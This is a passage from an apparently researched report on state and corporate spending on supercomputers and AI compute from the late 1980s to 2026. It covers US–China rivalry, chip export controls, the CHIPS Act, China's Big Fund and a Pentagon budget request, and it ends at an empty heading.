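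The Lisp machine industry alone was about thirty times as large as DARPA's cut of $16 million a year. The government did not start the collapse, since the hardware market failed in 1987 and Schwartz's reductions took effect in 1988 and 1989. But DARPA did have ties to the commercial market. It had encouraged Lisp machines in the 1970s and had given IntelliCorp and Teknowledge contracts to build its general-purpose expert system. Schwartz ended those contracts when both companies were already losing their commercial customers.

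Losing a third of DARPA's AI money seriously affected university departments, though it had little effect on the industry's finances. Universities did not sell order-processing systems to companies, and many of their AI laboratories had depended on DARPA since the 1960s. By late 1988, the agency estimated that Strategic Computing had helped about 120 students earn a master's degree in computer science and about 100 earn a doctorate.

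Neither collapse slowed the growth of computing power. Lisp machines failed because general-purpose computers were improving so fast, and private customers paid for that improvement. An IBM executive told Schwartz in the late 1980s that the company spent $1 billion a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframes, as much as Strategic Computing spent in a decade. Kahn and his colleagues had overlooked the personal computer, which most of them regarded with contempt. According to Roland and Shiman, competition in the personal computer market eventually led to far more research spending than DARPA's $1 billion.

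## 1994–2021: state supercomputers and the first national AI strategies

After Strategic Computing ended in 1993, governments kept buying the world's fastest computers, though seldom for AI. The buyers were nuclear-weapons laboratories, climate scientists and military universities, and newspapers usually covered the purchases as a contest between countries. Since 1993, the TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a very large system of linear equations. Speeds are given in teraflops (10^12 operations a second), petaflops (10^15) and exaflops (10^18). They are measured at 64-bit precision, whereas AI systems usually use 16 bits.

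### Computers in place of nuclear tests

The largest American computing programme of the 1990s began because the United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons. Congress imposed a moratorium in September 1992, so the Department of Energy, which builds the weapons, needed another way to check that ageing ones still worked. It started the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), which was separate from DARPA's similarly named programme. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which now runs the weapons laboratories, also attributes ASCI to the end of testing (NNSA 2022).

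The department wanted a 100-teraflops machine by 2004. The General Accounting Office's *DOE Needs to Improve Oversight of the $5 Billion Strategic Computing Initiative* (1999) explained why it needed so much computing power. Simulating an explosion in three dimensions instead of two made the calculation about 1,000 times larger, and more detailed physics could make it another 100,000 times larger. The department set the deadline because many weapons designers were close to retirement, and it wanted them to compare the simulations with what they remembered of real tests. Route Fifty's *Nuke systems get $2.5b in race against time* (1998) described this as a race against old age.

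In 1995 the department expected ASCI to cost $1.7 billion for fiscal years 1996 to 2001. By 1999 it estimated $2.9 billion for the same years and a total of $5.2 billion to 2004. Only a small part of this was for computers. Of the $516 million the department requested for 1999, $70 million was for new machines and $152 million for software. The first machine, ASCI Red, was the first computer to reach one teraflops, according to Sandia Lab News. ASCI White followed in 2000. It ran at 7.2 teraflops and cost $110 million.

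ASCI is therefore a poor example of a spending race. The weapons were a legacy of the rivalry with the Soviet Union, but the computing budget rose for a domestic reason after that rivalry ended.

### The Earth Simulator and the American reply

Japan's Earth Simulator took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2002 with 35.86 teraflops, almost five times ASCI White's speed. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004* calls a jump of that size unparalleled in the list's history. The project dated from 1997 and was again meant to serve a domestic need, in this case modeling the global climate and the interior of the earth.

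The Earth Simulator project cost 60 billion yen, or nearly $480 million at the average exchange rate of 2002. The Taipei Times (2002) gave about $350 million, which perhaps leaves out some related spending. An IBM executive told the paper that his company could build such a machine "in a heartbeat" for much less, and officials at the Livermore weapons laboratory claimed that their own machines were better value. But measured by performance on the ranking test, Livermore's ASCI White cost about $15 million per teraflops, compared with $10 million to $13 million for the Earth Simulator. ASCI White was more than a year older, however, and prices were falling fast.

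American officials reacted strongly to the Japanese machine. The National Research Council called it a "wake-up call" in *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), a study commissioned by the Department of Energy. In June 2004 Representative Judy Biggert introduced a bill for a new American supercomputer. The bill, the U.S. Congress' *Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act of 2004* (2004), stated in its findings that the United States "no longer has a clear lead". Two weeks later the House Committee on Science met and deleted the findings, but it repeated the point in its report on the bill, which has the same title (2004). At that meeting, a congressman proposed an amendment for studies of the ethical and legal implications of creating artificial intelligence, then withdrew it.

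The law authorised $165 million over three years, including $50 million for 2005. An authorisation only permits a later appropriation, and for 2005 Congress appropriated $30 million, including $25 million for hardware, according to CRA's *Supercomputing Authorization Heads to President* (2004). This added about 3.5% to the $862.6 million that federal agencies had spent on high-performance computing research in 2003. The President meanwhile proposed cutting the wider federal computing research programme from $2.2 billion to $2.0 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004).

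The United States regained the lead before the bill became law. In November 2004 IBM's Blue Gene, built for the Livermore laboratory to help assess ageing nuclear weapons, took first place, and a NASA machine came second. Marc Snir, who co-chaired the National Research Council's study, told UPI in a report carried by Space Daily that owning the fastest machine did not prove leadership, and that he worried more about the country's investment plans. In the terms of Richardson's model, the United States did react to Japan, but only very slightly, and the weapons programme would probably have bought its computers anyway.

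### China's machines and the refused Intel licence

China had no computers on the TOP500 list in 2001 and 61 ten years later, second only to the United States with 255, according to Michigan Public (2011). Tianhe-1A, a $60 million machine from the National University of Defense Technology, took first place in November 2010 with 2.57 petaflops. Its main processors came from Intel and Nvidia, but SIAM News noted that the Chinese network connecting them was twice as fast as the commodity product that many rivals used.

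The same university's Tianhe-2 took the lead in June 2013 with 33.86 petaflops, two years earlier than outsiders had expected. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2013) put its cost at $100 million, while CCAS's *China-S&T* gives 2.5 billion yuan, then about $400 million. The higher figure is more believable because it implies that the cost per petaflops halved from $23 million in under three years, while the lower figure implies that it fell to $3 million. Electricity cost another 400,000 to 600,000 yuan a day, and researchers complained that there was little software to run.

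Tianhe-2 is the best candidate for a supercomputer that a government bought because of its rivals. According to The Next Platform's *China Topples United States As Top Supercomputer User* (2016), many people dismissed it as a "stunt machine" that China had built because it could afford to and wanted to top the list of the fastest supercomputers. This was an outsiders' view, and the machine did useful work on railway design, earthquakes and genetics. But a buyer who needed only that work would probably have wanted a smaller computer and more programmers.

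In February 2015 the US Commerce Department placed the university and three national supercomputing centres on its Entity List, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) says the two Tianhe machines were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". The department's official policy was to judge each application on its merits, but it refused Intel a licence to supply chips to upgrade Tianhe-2. The refusal became public that April.

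American suspicion of China's supercomputers was reasonable, because American weapons designers had relied on such machines for decades. Chinese planners could just as reasonably have suspected the supercomputers at Livermore, whose purpose was publicly known. This was an ordinary security dilemma, except that the United States responded by restricting China's hardware instead of buying more for itself.

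Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who helps compile the TOP500, summed up China's policy after the refusal as "anything but from the US" in his 2016 presentation *International HPC Activities*. In June 2016 the Sunway TaihuLight took first place on the TOP500 with 93 petaflops, using processors designed and made in China. It cost 1.8 billion yuan (about $280 million), including the building and software.

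The refusal can't have caused TaihuLight, since sixteen months is too short to design a new processor and build a machine around it. A state programme for advanced chips had supported TaihuLight's processor, and an earlier Sunway computer already used a Chinese processor. But the refusal did remove American chips as an alternative. China's next five-year plan called for a domestic supercomputer industry and an exascale machine with no American chips, and Tianhe-2's upgrade went ahead with a Chinese accelerator.

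TaihuLight was hard to use well. On a second test, which puts more strain on memory, it reached only 0.3% of its theoretical peak. To adapt one climate program to the machine, a team of ten expanded the code from 20,000 lines to 100,000. Even so, three of the six finalists for that year's Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, used TaihuLight.

### The American exascale programme

The US Energy Department had already ordered its own supercomputers when TaihuLight appeared. Dongarra lists $525 million of systems for three laboratories in 2017 and 2018, each of around 100 petaflops. One of them, Summit at Oak Ridge, took the lead back from China in June 2018. The department bought through a partnership of its laboratories, and its official history (Department of Energy, 2023) calls joint procurement a "dramatic success".

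In 2017 the department promised $258 million to six American companies, including AMD and Nvidia, for research on the technology needed for exascale machines, which pass one exaflops. In 2019 it signed contracts worth about $600 million each for two such machines, Frontier at Oak Ridge and El Capitan at Livermore. Frontier became the fastest machine on the list in 2022 and El Capitan in 2024.

| Machine | Took first place | Best speed on the ranking test (petaflops) | Reported cost |
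|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI White (US) | November 2000 | 0.0072 | $110m |
| Earth Simulator (Japan) | June 2002 | 0.0359 | $350m–$480m |
| Tianhe-1A (China) | November 2010 | 2.57 | $60m |
| Tianhe-2 (China) | June 2013 | 33.9 | $100m–$400m |
| Sunway TaihuLight (China) | June 2016 | 93 | $280m |
| Frontier (US) | June 2022 | 1,353 | about $600m |
| El Capitan (US) | November 2024 | 1,809 | about $600m |

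El Capitan is about 250,000 times as fast as ASCI White and cost five to six times as much, although the two cost figures cover different things. Better chips account for nearly all of the improvement, and the commercial market paid for most of their development.

The United States had mixed motives for its exascale programme. El Capitan serves the weapons programme that began with ASCI, and the laboratories replace their large machines every five years or so regardless of what China does. But President Obama ordered a national exascale effort in July 2015, when China's Tianhe-2 had led the TOP500 list for two years, and officials often cited foreign competition. Rivalry probably didn't create the demand for the machines, but it may have brought them forward or made them larger.

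In April 2021 the Department of Commerce (2021) added seven more Chinese supercomputing bodies to its export control list, including the national centre in Shenzhen. It said that almost all modern weapons depend on supercomputers. Five years later, *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) described the Shenzhen centre's LineShine computer, which uses custom Chinese processors and ran the test used to rank supercomputers at 2.198 exaflops, faster than El Capitan. The controls did not keep China out of exascale computing, though they may have delayed it or made it more expensive.

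### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

Governments began writing national AI strategies after AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in March 2016. Most experts had expected human players to stay ahead for years because Go, which originated in China, has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Chinese authorities stopped live broadcasts of the match.

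In July 2017 China's State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. People who advised the government have described Lee Sedol's defeat by the Go program AlphaGo as China's "Sputnik moment", but officials had begun preparing the plan before Ke Jie lost to the program, and the Obama administration had published its own AI research strategy in October 2016. AlphaGo probably helped Chinese officials win support for a policy they were already considering.

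The plan's best-known figures are its targets for total sales by companies in China's core AI industry, which were 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. It did not give a total for state spending.

### The first two phases of the chip fund

China put much larger identifiable sums into semiconductors. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, started in September 2014 with 138.7 billion yuan (about $20 billion at 6.9 yuan to the dollar). Its second phase, in October 2019, had about 204 billion yuan (about $30 billion at the same rate). The Finance Ministry was a major investor, along with state-owned companies including China's tobacco monopoly.

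The Big Fund invested about 20% of its capital each year, unusually fast for a government guidance fund. In the first phase, this was around 28 billion yuan ($4 billion) a year. Most of the money went into chip factories, and little of what they made was for AI.

When the first phase began, China was spending more on imported chips than on imported oil, which was sufficient reason to start it. The phase was not a response to the Commerce Department's listing of the supercomputing centres, which came five months later, or to AlphaGo's victory over Lee, which came eighteen months later. The second phase looks more like a reaction, since it came five months after Washington restricted sales to Huawei, the telecommunications company, but officials had been planning it before the restrictions. A third, larger phase followed in 2024.

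### What China really spent on AI research

In 2018 General VeraLinn Jamieson of the US Air Force put China's AI spending at $12 billion for 2017 and predicted at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not explain how she reached these figures or say that they referred to public money or research, but commentators soon compared the $70 billion with the Pentagon's research budget.

In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to check such claims against Chinese documents. China publishes no total for AI, so they took the Finance Ministry's figures for all research in 2018 and estimated what share was related to AI.

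The estimate for basic research was based on spending by the country's main science foundation. A keyword search of its grants found that 3.1% of the money went to AI. The foundation's own figures for its principal programme put the share at 1.2%, or 3.2% with automation included. Applying a range of 1% to 3% to the 64.9 billion yuan the ministry had reported for basic research gave between $90 million and $290 million for AI.

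Applied research and development was nearly six times as large, at 371.8 billion yuan, and harder to classify. Acharya and Arnold read 40 funding calls from a national programme, which together described 594 sub-projects. Only 22 sub-projects mentioned AI, intelligent systems or specific AI methods. Including robotics and anything "smart" raised the number to 85. They estimated AI's share at 3% to 10%.

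Their military figure is close to guesswork. It starts from 308.8 billion yuan of science spending that the ministry had left unexplained. They assumed that all of it was military, though they thought this highly unlikely. They also assumed that 60% of it was for research, and that between 1% and 10% of the research was on AI.

| Type of AI research, 2018 | Low estimate | High estimate | Certainty |
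|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $0.09bn | $0.29bn | low to moderate |
| Applied research and development | $1.6bn | $5.4bn | low |
| Military | $0.3bn | $2.7bn | very low |
| Total | $2.0bn | $8.4bn | very low |

Acharya and Arnold asked readers to conclude from these figures only that spending was on the order of a few billion dollars, and at most closer to $10 billion. Jamieson's $70 billion is more than eight times their highest total and 35 times their lowest. Her forecast was for two years later and may have included private spending, so it was not necessarily wrong, but the people who quoted it as China's public research budget overstated that budget roughly tenfold.

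Guidance funds do not close the gap. Acharya and Arnold found 48 that might invest in AI, with combined targets of $628 billion, but Chinese funds had typically raised no more than a third of what they announced. Using generous assumptions about how fast the funds invested and how much went to AI, Acharya and Arnold estimated that they invested between $2 billion and $8 billion in AI businesses in 2018. Most of that was not for research, and a fair comparison would also have to count American venture capital.

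The estimate has several weaknesses. It assumes that every sub-project in a programme received the same amount, and it uses calls issued mostly after 2018 to describe spending in 2018. It also leaves out purchases of finished systems and the number of chips China bought. According to the South China Morning Post, a later CSET study of more than 18,300 Chinese military contracts concluded that China's armed forces might be spending at least as much on AI as America's. The military part of the estimate may therefore be too low, but it would have to be too low by about $60 billion for the popular figure to be correct.

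For 2020, the United States planned nearly $1 billion for civilian AI research and about $4 billion for the Pentagon, which is within the range for Chinese spending. Washington's mistake was far larger than the one that started a spiral in the example from Richardson's model. But American public spending on AI did not rise sharply in response, which suggests that the alarm affected speeches more than budgets.

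### The American response up to 2021

In August 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI, led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In February 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to prioritize AI, but the order provided no new money.

In its final report, in March 2021, the commission argued that the United States was unprepared to compete with China in AI. It recommended doubling civilian spending on AI research every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026, and said the Pentagon should spend at least $8 billion a year on AI by 2025. It also called for subsidies for chip factories and a national research resource that would give academics access to computing power they could not afford.

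Congress had passed its main AI law two months earlier, as part of the defence act for 2021. The National AI Initiative Act authorised a little over $6 billion for civilian agencies over five years, about a tenth of the $62 billion total in the commission's schedule. Like the supercomputing law of 2004, the act left the money to later appropriations. Civilian spending on AI research grew afterwards but remained at most a few billion dollars a year, while the proposal for chip subsidies was much more successful.

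The commission based much of its case on rivalry with China, and several of its members came from technology companies that stood to gain from a larger budget. Neither fact makes its recommendations wrong. Congress never came close to funding the $32 billion the commission proposed, so that figure doesn't count as government spending.

### How the largest AI machines moved to companies

While governments competed for the top of the TOP500, the most important AI work ran on much cheaper equipment. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest with a neural network they had trained on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games. Oak Ridge's Titan supercomputer, which opened the same year, had more than 18,000 Nvidia GPUs. These were also suited to deep learning, but the laboratory had bought them for physics.

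Companies moved faster once the method worked. Google designed its own AI accelerators and ran AlphaGo on 48 of them against Lee and on only four against Ke. According to Dongarra's presentation, the slowest of the 500 computers on the June 2016 list belonged to a Chinese internet company and used Nvidia chips, which is a small sign of the same change.

State laboratories had obligations besides AI. Weapons scientists and climate modellers needed 64-bit arithmetic, while neural networks train well at 16 bits or fewer. American law also required the new civilian machines to be shared among researchers by competitive review, so no single group could easily use a whole machine for months. A company could buy thousands of accelerators, give them all to one project and pay for them with revenue from the resulting product. In 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built a machine with 10,000 GPUs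 for the AI company OpenAI, and said it would rank among the world's five fastest supercomputers.

In the data that Pilz and colleagues collected, companies' share of AI computing performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Even the newest state supercomputers are now small by AI standards. LineShine, for example, has a theoretical peak of 11 exaflops at 16-bit precision, roughly a twentieth of what xAI's Colossus had reached more than a year earlier.

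## 2022–2024: chip export controls and chip subsidies

By 2022, Chinese and American companies were training AI on the same accelerators, most of which Nvidia designed in California and TSMC manufactured in Taiwan. A government that wanted an advantage in compute could therefore keep chips from its rival or pay for factories at home, as well as buy machines. The United States began restricting chips and subsidising factories in August 2022. President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on 9 August, and on 26 August officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its best chips to China. According to GAO, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, describes the subsidies and the restrictions as a single policy.

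### The rules of October 2022

The August order covered the A100 and the forthcoming H100. Nvidia warned investors that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, as McGregor (2022) reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*. General rules followed on 7 October.

The rules required a licence to export a chip to China only if it had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes, which makes chips comparable across precisions. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 4,992. Interconnect is the link through which chips exchange data. Its speed matters because thousands of chips must constantly share results when they train a large model.

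The rules also required a licence to supply chipmaking tools to Chinese factories that made logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, or advanced memory chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set a "presumption of denial" for Chinese-owned factories and case-by-case review for foreign-owned ones. Americans also needed permission to help such factories in person. The United States later persuaded Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential tools, to adopt similar limits.

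The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so US export controls can bind Taiwanese and Korean companies.

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls by saying that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. In another example of the security dilemma, the bureau applied the controls to all Chinese buyers because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" made it hard to tell civilian customers from military ones.

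The same document directly links the US decision to China's published ambitions by citing its aim, from the 2017 plan, of leading the world in AI by 2030. Three weeks before the rules appeared, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

Nvidia found a legal way around the chip limits within weeks. Its A800 was an A100 with the link between chips slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and in March 2023 it added the H800, an H100 with a similarly slowed link. Both did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

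On 17 October 2023 the bureau closed this gap by dropping the interconnect test, so that a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added a test of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Otherwise a designer could have sold many smaller chips, each scoring under 4,800, for customers to combine. CSET explains that a data-centre chip scoring as little as 1,600 now needed a full licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Exporters of some weaker chips had to give the government 25 days' notice.

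The bureau extended the chip controls to 43 more countries and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. Chinese firms could still legally rent restricted chips from foreign cloud companies.

Nvidia responded with the H20. Its score of 2,368 was just below 2,400, where even the notice requirement began for chips of its density (about 2.9). The scores below are calculated from Nvidia's published speeds.

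| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Interconnect (gigabytes a second) | Licence needed for China from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | August 2022 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | August 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | October 2023 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | April 2025 |

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but moves data in and out of memory faster. It is therefore poor for training large models but quite good for running them once they are trained.

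The December 2024 revision focused on China's ability to make its own accelerators. Its most important target was high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an accelerator's processor and supply it with data. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that this memory makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Three companies dominate the market, two of them South Korean, and Huawei was buying mainly from one of these, Samsung. The bureau also restricted 24 more types of chip-making equipment and added 140 organisations to its Entity List.

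By 2024 the stated aims were broader. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists two: to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare, and to impair its development of "an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". Critics say the controls helped to build such an industry, which makes the second aim a good test of the policy.

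### How Chinese companies bought ahead of each deadline

New rules take months to draft and often leak, which gives customers time to stock up. By August 2023, two months before the first revision, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to a Financial Times report carried by Malay Mail (2023). About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, or about $10,000 each, and the other $4 billion was for delivery in 2024. The Financial Times explained that the companies feared new controls, according to JW Insights, a Chinese trade publication.

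Nvidia gave a more ordinary explanation, telling Yicai in *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* that internet companies spend billions on data centres every year and often order many months ahead. Both explanations are probably right, since ChatGPT had appeared nine months earlier and all four companies were building language models.

Much of the $4 billion order came too late to avoid the revised export controls. The revision was due to take effect in mid-November 2023, but officials told Nvidia in October that it applied to its main chips immediately. Any A800s and H800s due in 2024 therefore needed licences that the government was unlikely to grant. Fortune (2024) reported that China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell to a "mid-single-digit percentage" in the quarter that ended in January 2024. Nvidia had earlier put the combined share of China and the other affected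 countries at 20% to 25%.

Sales recovered once the H20 was available. A year later, Nvidia's quarterly revenue from China had nearly tripled to about $5.5 billion, according to S&P Global (2025). DeepSeek's success reportedly increased demand further. Chinese firms may also have been stocking up in case President Trump tightened the rules, according to Fortune (2025).

He did so on 9 April 2025. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in that quarter before the new licence requirement, and said it was unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It made those sales in little more than ten weeks, so H20s alone were selling slightly faster than all its products had sold in China in the previous quarter. Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. By February 2026, after further changes in both countries' rules, Nvidia was assuming no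 revenue from data-centre processors in China.

Some demand moved to Chinese suppliers, slowly at first. In August 2023 Baidu reportedly ordered 1,600 of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators for 450 million yuan, or about $62 million. That was roughly 6% of what the four internet companies were paying for A800s that year. By May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying the restrictions had nearly halved the company's share of the Chinese market. He was lobbying against the controls at the time, but Nvidia's share had clearly fallen.

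### What the CHIPS Act paid for

The CHIPS and Science Act appropriated $52.7 billion for chips, including $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for Commerce Department research. Most of the rest went to a defence fund. News reports often gave the Act's size as $280 billion, but most of that was research spending that the law authorised but did not appropriate.

The law also created a 25% tax credit for investment in chip factories and their equipment, with no overall cap. For a big project, the credit can be worth more than the grant. If all of TSMC's planned $65 billion investment in Arizona qualified, the credit would be worth about $16 billion, compared with a grant of $6.6 billion. In July 2025, Congress raised the rate to 35% for facilities that open in 2026 or later, if construction starts by the end of 2026.

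The Commerce Department signed most of the large CHIPS Act grant agreements in the last two months of 2024, more than two years after the law passed. The four largest grants total about $25 billion.

| Company | Grant agreed in late 2024 | Company's planned US investment |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9bn | nearly $90bn |
| TSMC | $6.6bn | over $65bn |
| Micron | $6.2bn | about $125bn over two decades |
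| Samsung | $4.7bn | over $37bn |

Companies that accepted the subsidies agreed not to expand advanced chip-making in China for ten years, so the subsidies also served the purpose of the export controls.

By 2025 the industry's trade association had counted more than $500 billion of announced private projects. Some of these plans span decades, and the subsidy didn't cause all of them. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020, two years before the law. When it raised its planned American investment to $165 billion in March 2025, it received no additional grant, but President Trump was threatening tariffs on imported chips. The law probably made the Arizona site larger and kept Intel and Samsung from dropping their plans, but it is hard to say how much of the $500 billion would have been invested elsewhere or not at all without it.

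### Why factory subsidies take years to add compute

TSMC's first Arizona factory took more than four years to go from announcement to volume production in late 2024, even though the project went about as well as such a project can. The company had to put up the building, install hundreds of machines and adjust them until enough of the chips worked. In October 2025 the factory produced its first wafer, a disc of unfinished chips, for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. TSMC still did the advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory, in Taiwan. The finished accelerators then needed a data centre with enough electricity.

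Other projects have been slower. Intel announced two factories in Ohio in January 2022 and planned to start production in 2025, but it has since postponed the first to 2030 or 2031.

Much of the subsidised capacity will not make accelerators. Micron makes memory, which AI systems need in large quantities, but other grants support chips for cars and industrial machines. TSMC might also have built its Arizona capacity in Taiwan without the subsidy. In that case, the subsidy protects the United States against a blockade or an earthquake in Taiwan but adds little to the world's supply of compute.

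### The government's shareholding in Intel

In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's grants into a stake of about 10% in the company. The government took 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, a total of $8.9 billion. It paid with $5.7 billion of CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion from a related programme to make secure chips for the military. Intel had already received $2.2 billion in grants, less than 30% of its main award.

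The new agreement involved no new money, so counting both the grants and the shareholding would count the same dollars twice. Under the original agreement, the government paid Intel as its factories reached milestones. The new agreement dropped those milestones, which gave Intel its cash sooner but removed one of the government's ways of making sure the factories get built. It also gave taxpayers a chance of profit. The arrangement resembles a Chinese guidance fund's stake more than a traditional American subsidy, although the government agreed not to take a seat on Intel's board.

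### Phase three of China's chip fund

China set up the third phase of its Big Fund on 24 May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion). The Finance Ministry is the largest shareholder, and investment firms owned by the Beijing and Shenzhen governments also contributed. The six largest state banks together promised 114 billion yuan, a third of the total. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, four of them promised 21.5 billion yuan each, the Bank of Communications 20 billion and the Postal Savings Bank 8 billion.

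Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* says that the third phase was meant to increase production of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and notes that it is roughly as large as the CHIPS Act's $52.7 billion. The comparison is reasonable for the headline totals, but the fund buys shares that it may one day sell, while most of the American money was originally for grants. The totals also leave out the American tax credit and China's local subsidies and cheap loans.

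The 344 billion yuan is registered capital, which the shareholders pay in gradually, and the banks expected to take up to ten years. If the fund invests evenly over ten years, it will spend about $5 billion a year. If it invests 20% of its capital a year, as the Big Fund did before, it will spend about $9.5 billion a year. Chinese leaders also had reasons to be careful with the fund. The Standard reports that they were frustrated by years of failure to replace American chips, and that investigators were examining the fund's former head for corruption.

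### Whether the controls slowed China or built up its chip industry

In Richardson's model, the controls were an attempt to raise b, which measures how strongly cost restrains China. Critics say they instead raised h, China's grievance. Both could have happened, because the controls could make China spend more and get less compute for each yuan.

Nvidia's sales suggest that export controls reduced the new training capacity Chinese buyers got from the company, even though they paid it more. A billion dollars bought about 100,000 A800s in 2023, or 31 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision. In 2024, distributors reportedly charged $12,000 or more for an H20, so the same sum bought at most about 12 EFLOPS. Nvidia's revenue from China rose by only about two-thirds, from $10.3 billion in its 2024 fiscal year to $17.1 billion in the next. This calculation is rough because the revenue includes gaming chips.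 It also understates the H20's value for running models, where memory speed matters more.

The controls on chipmaking tools probably did more lasting damage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* argues that the Dutch ban on selling these machines to China should, in principle, prevent China from making chips at two or three nanometres. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has made seven-nanometre AI chips for Huawei by using older machines to print each layer in several passes, which is slower and wastes more chips.

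American exports of chip-making equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The real decline was smaller, because those figures leave out sales through other countries, and American toolmakers had moved some production abroad. Industry sources also told CSIS that Chinese chipmakers had bought restricted equipment through shell companies.

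On the other side, Whitney argues in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024) that the controls sped up and enlarged Chinese efforts to replace American technology. Wang likewise thinks they accelerated state spending. She points out that Beijing set up a separate AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan in January 2025, days after Washington tightened the rules again. But a fund that size takes longer than a few days to organise, so the timing shows little about that rule's effect.

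The third phase of the Big Fund is also weaker evidence than it looks. The fund's phases have come roughly every five years since 2014, so a third was due even without the controls, and ChatGPT had given Beijing another reason to pay for one. Its size is better evidence that the controls had some effect. The third phase was 69% larger than the second, which was 47% larger than the first. If the third had also grown by 47%, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, which is 44 billion yuan (about $6 billion) less than it was. Two earlier phases are far too few to establish a trend, and American pressure may already have enlarged the second. Still, $6 billion over several years is a more plausible guess at what the controls added to the fund than the full $47.5 billion.

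The controls probably helped Chinese chip designers mainly by giving them customers. The designers already had access to state money before 2022, but an internet company that could buy A100s had little reason to rewrite its software for an unproven Huawei chip. After October 2023, it had a strong reason to do so. Huawei still depended on Samsung for memory, so the December 2024 rules could hurt it, but it now had large domestic customers that wanted its accelerators to work.

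## 2025–2026: the United States

Export controls limited what China could buy. To add compute at home, Washington relied mostly on private companies in 2025 and 2026, and helped them with land, permits and tax relief. The main exception is the Pentagon's fiscal year 2027 request of $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", none of which Congress had approved as of 3 December 2026.

### Three figures for one request

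News reports have put the size of the Pentagon's programme at $46 billion, $29.5 billion and $4.2 billion. The line items at the end of the Department of War's budget overview show how these figures are related.

| Who would spend it | Type of account | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary ("AI Arsenal") | Procurement | $29.5bn |
| Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) | Procurement | $4.2bn |
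| DISA | Operation and maintenance | $12.3bn |
| Total | | $46.0bn |

Defence Blog reported the $4.2 billion because that line in the procurement tables has the programme's name on it. The $29.5 billion is easier to miss because it is listed under "Major Equipment". Its own name, AI Arsenal, appears in a separate volume, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026). Procurement money makes up 73% of the programme, but anyone who saw only the $4.2 billion would suppose that most of the programme was in research or operations accounts.

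Other published totals include slightly different items. The newsletter Federal Budget IQ lists $12.4 billion for DISA operations instead of $12.3 billion, apparently because it includes $85 million of building repairs that the Pentagon listed elsewhere. The $58.5 billion that MeriTalk reported for "AI and joint command and control" is the $46 billion plus $12.5 billion for other systems, such as the Maven targeting software.

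### What the money would buy

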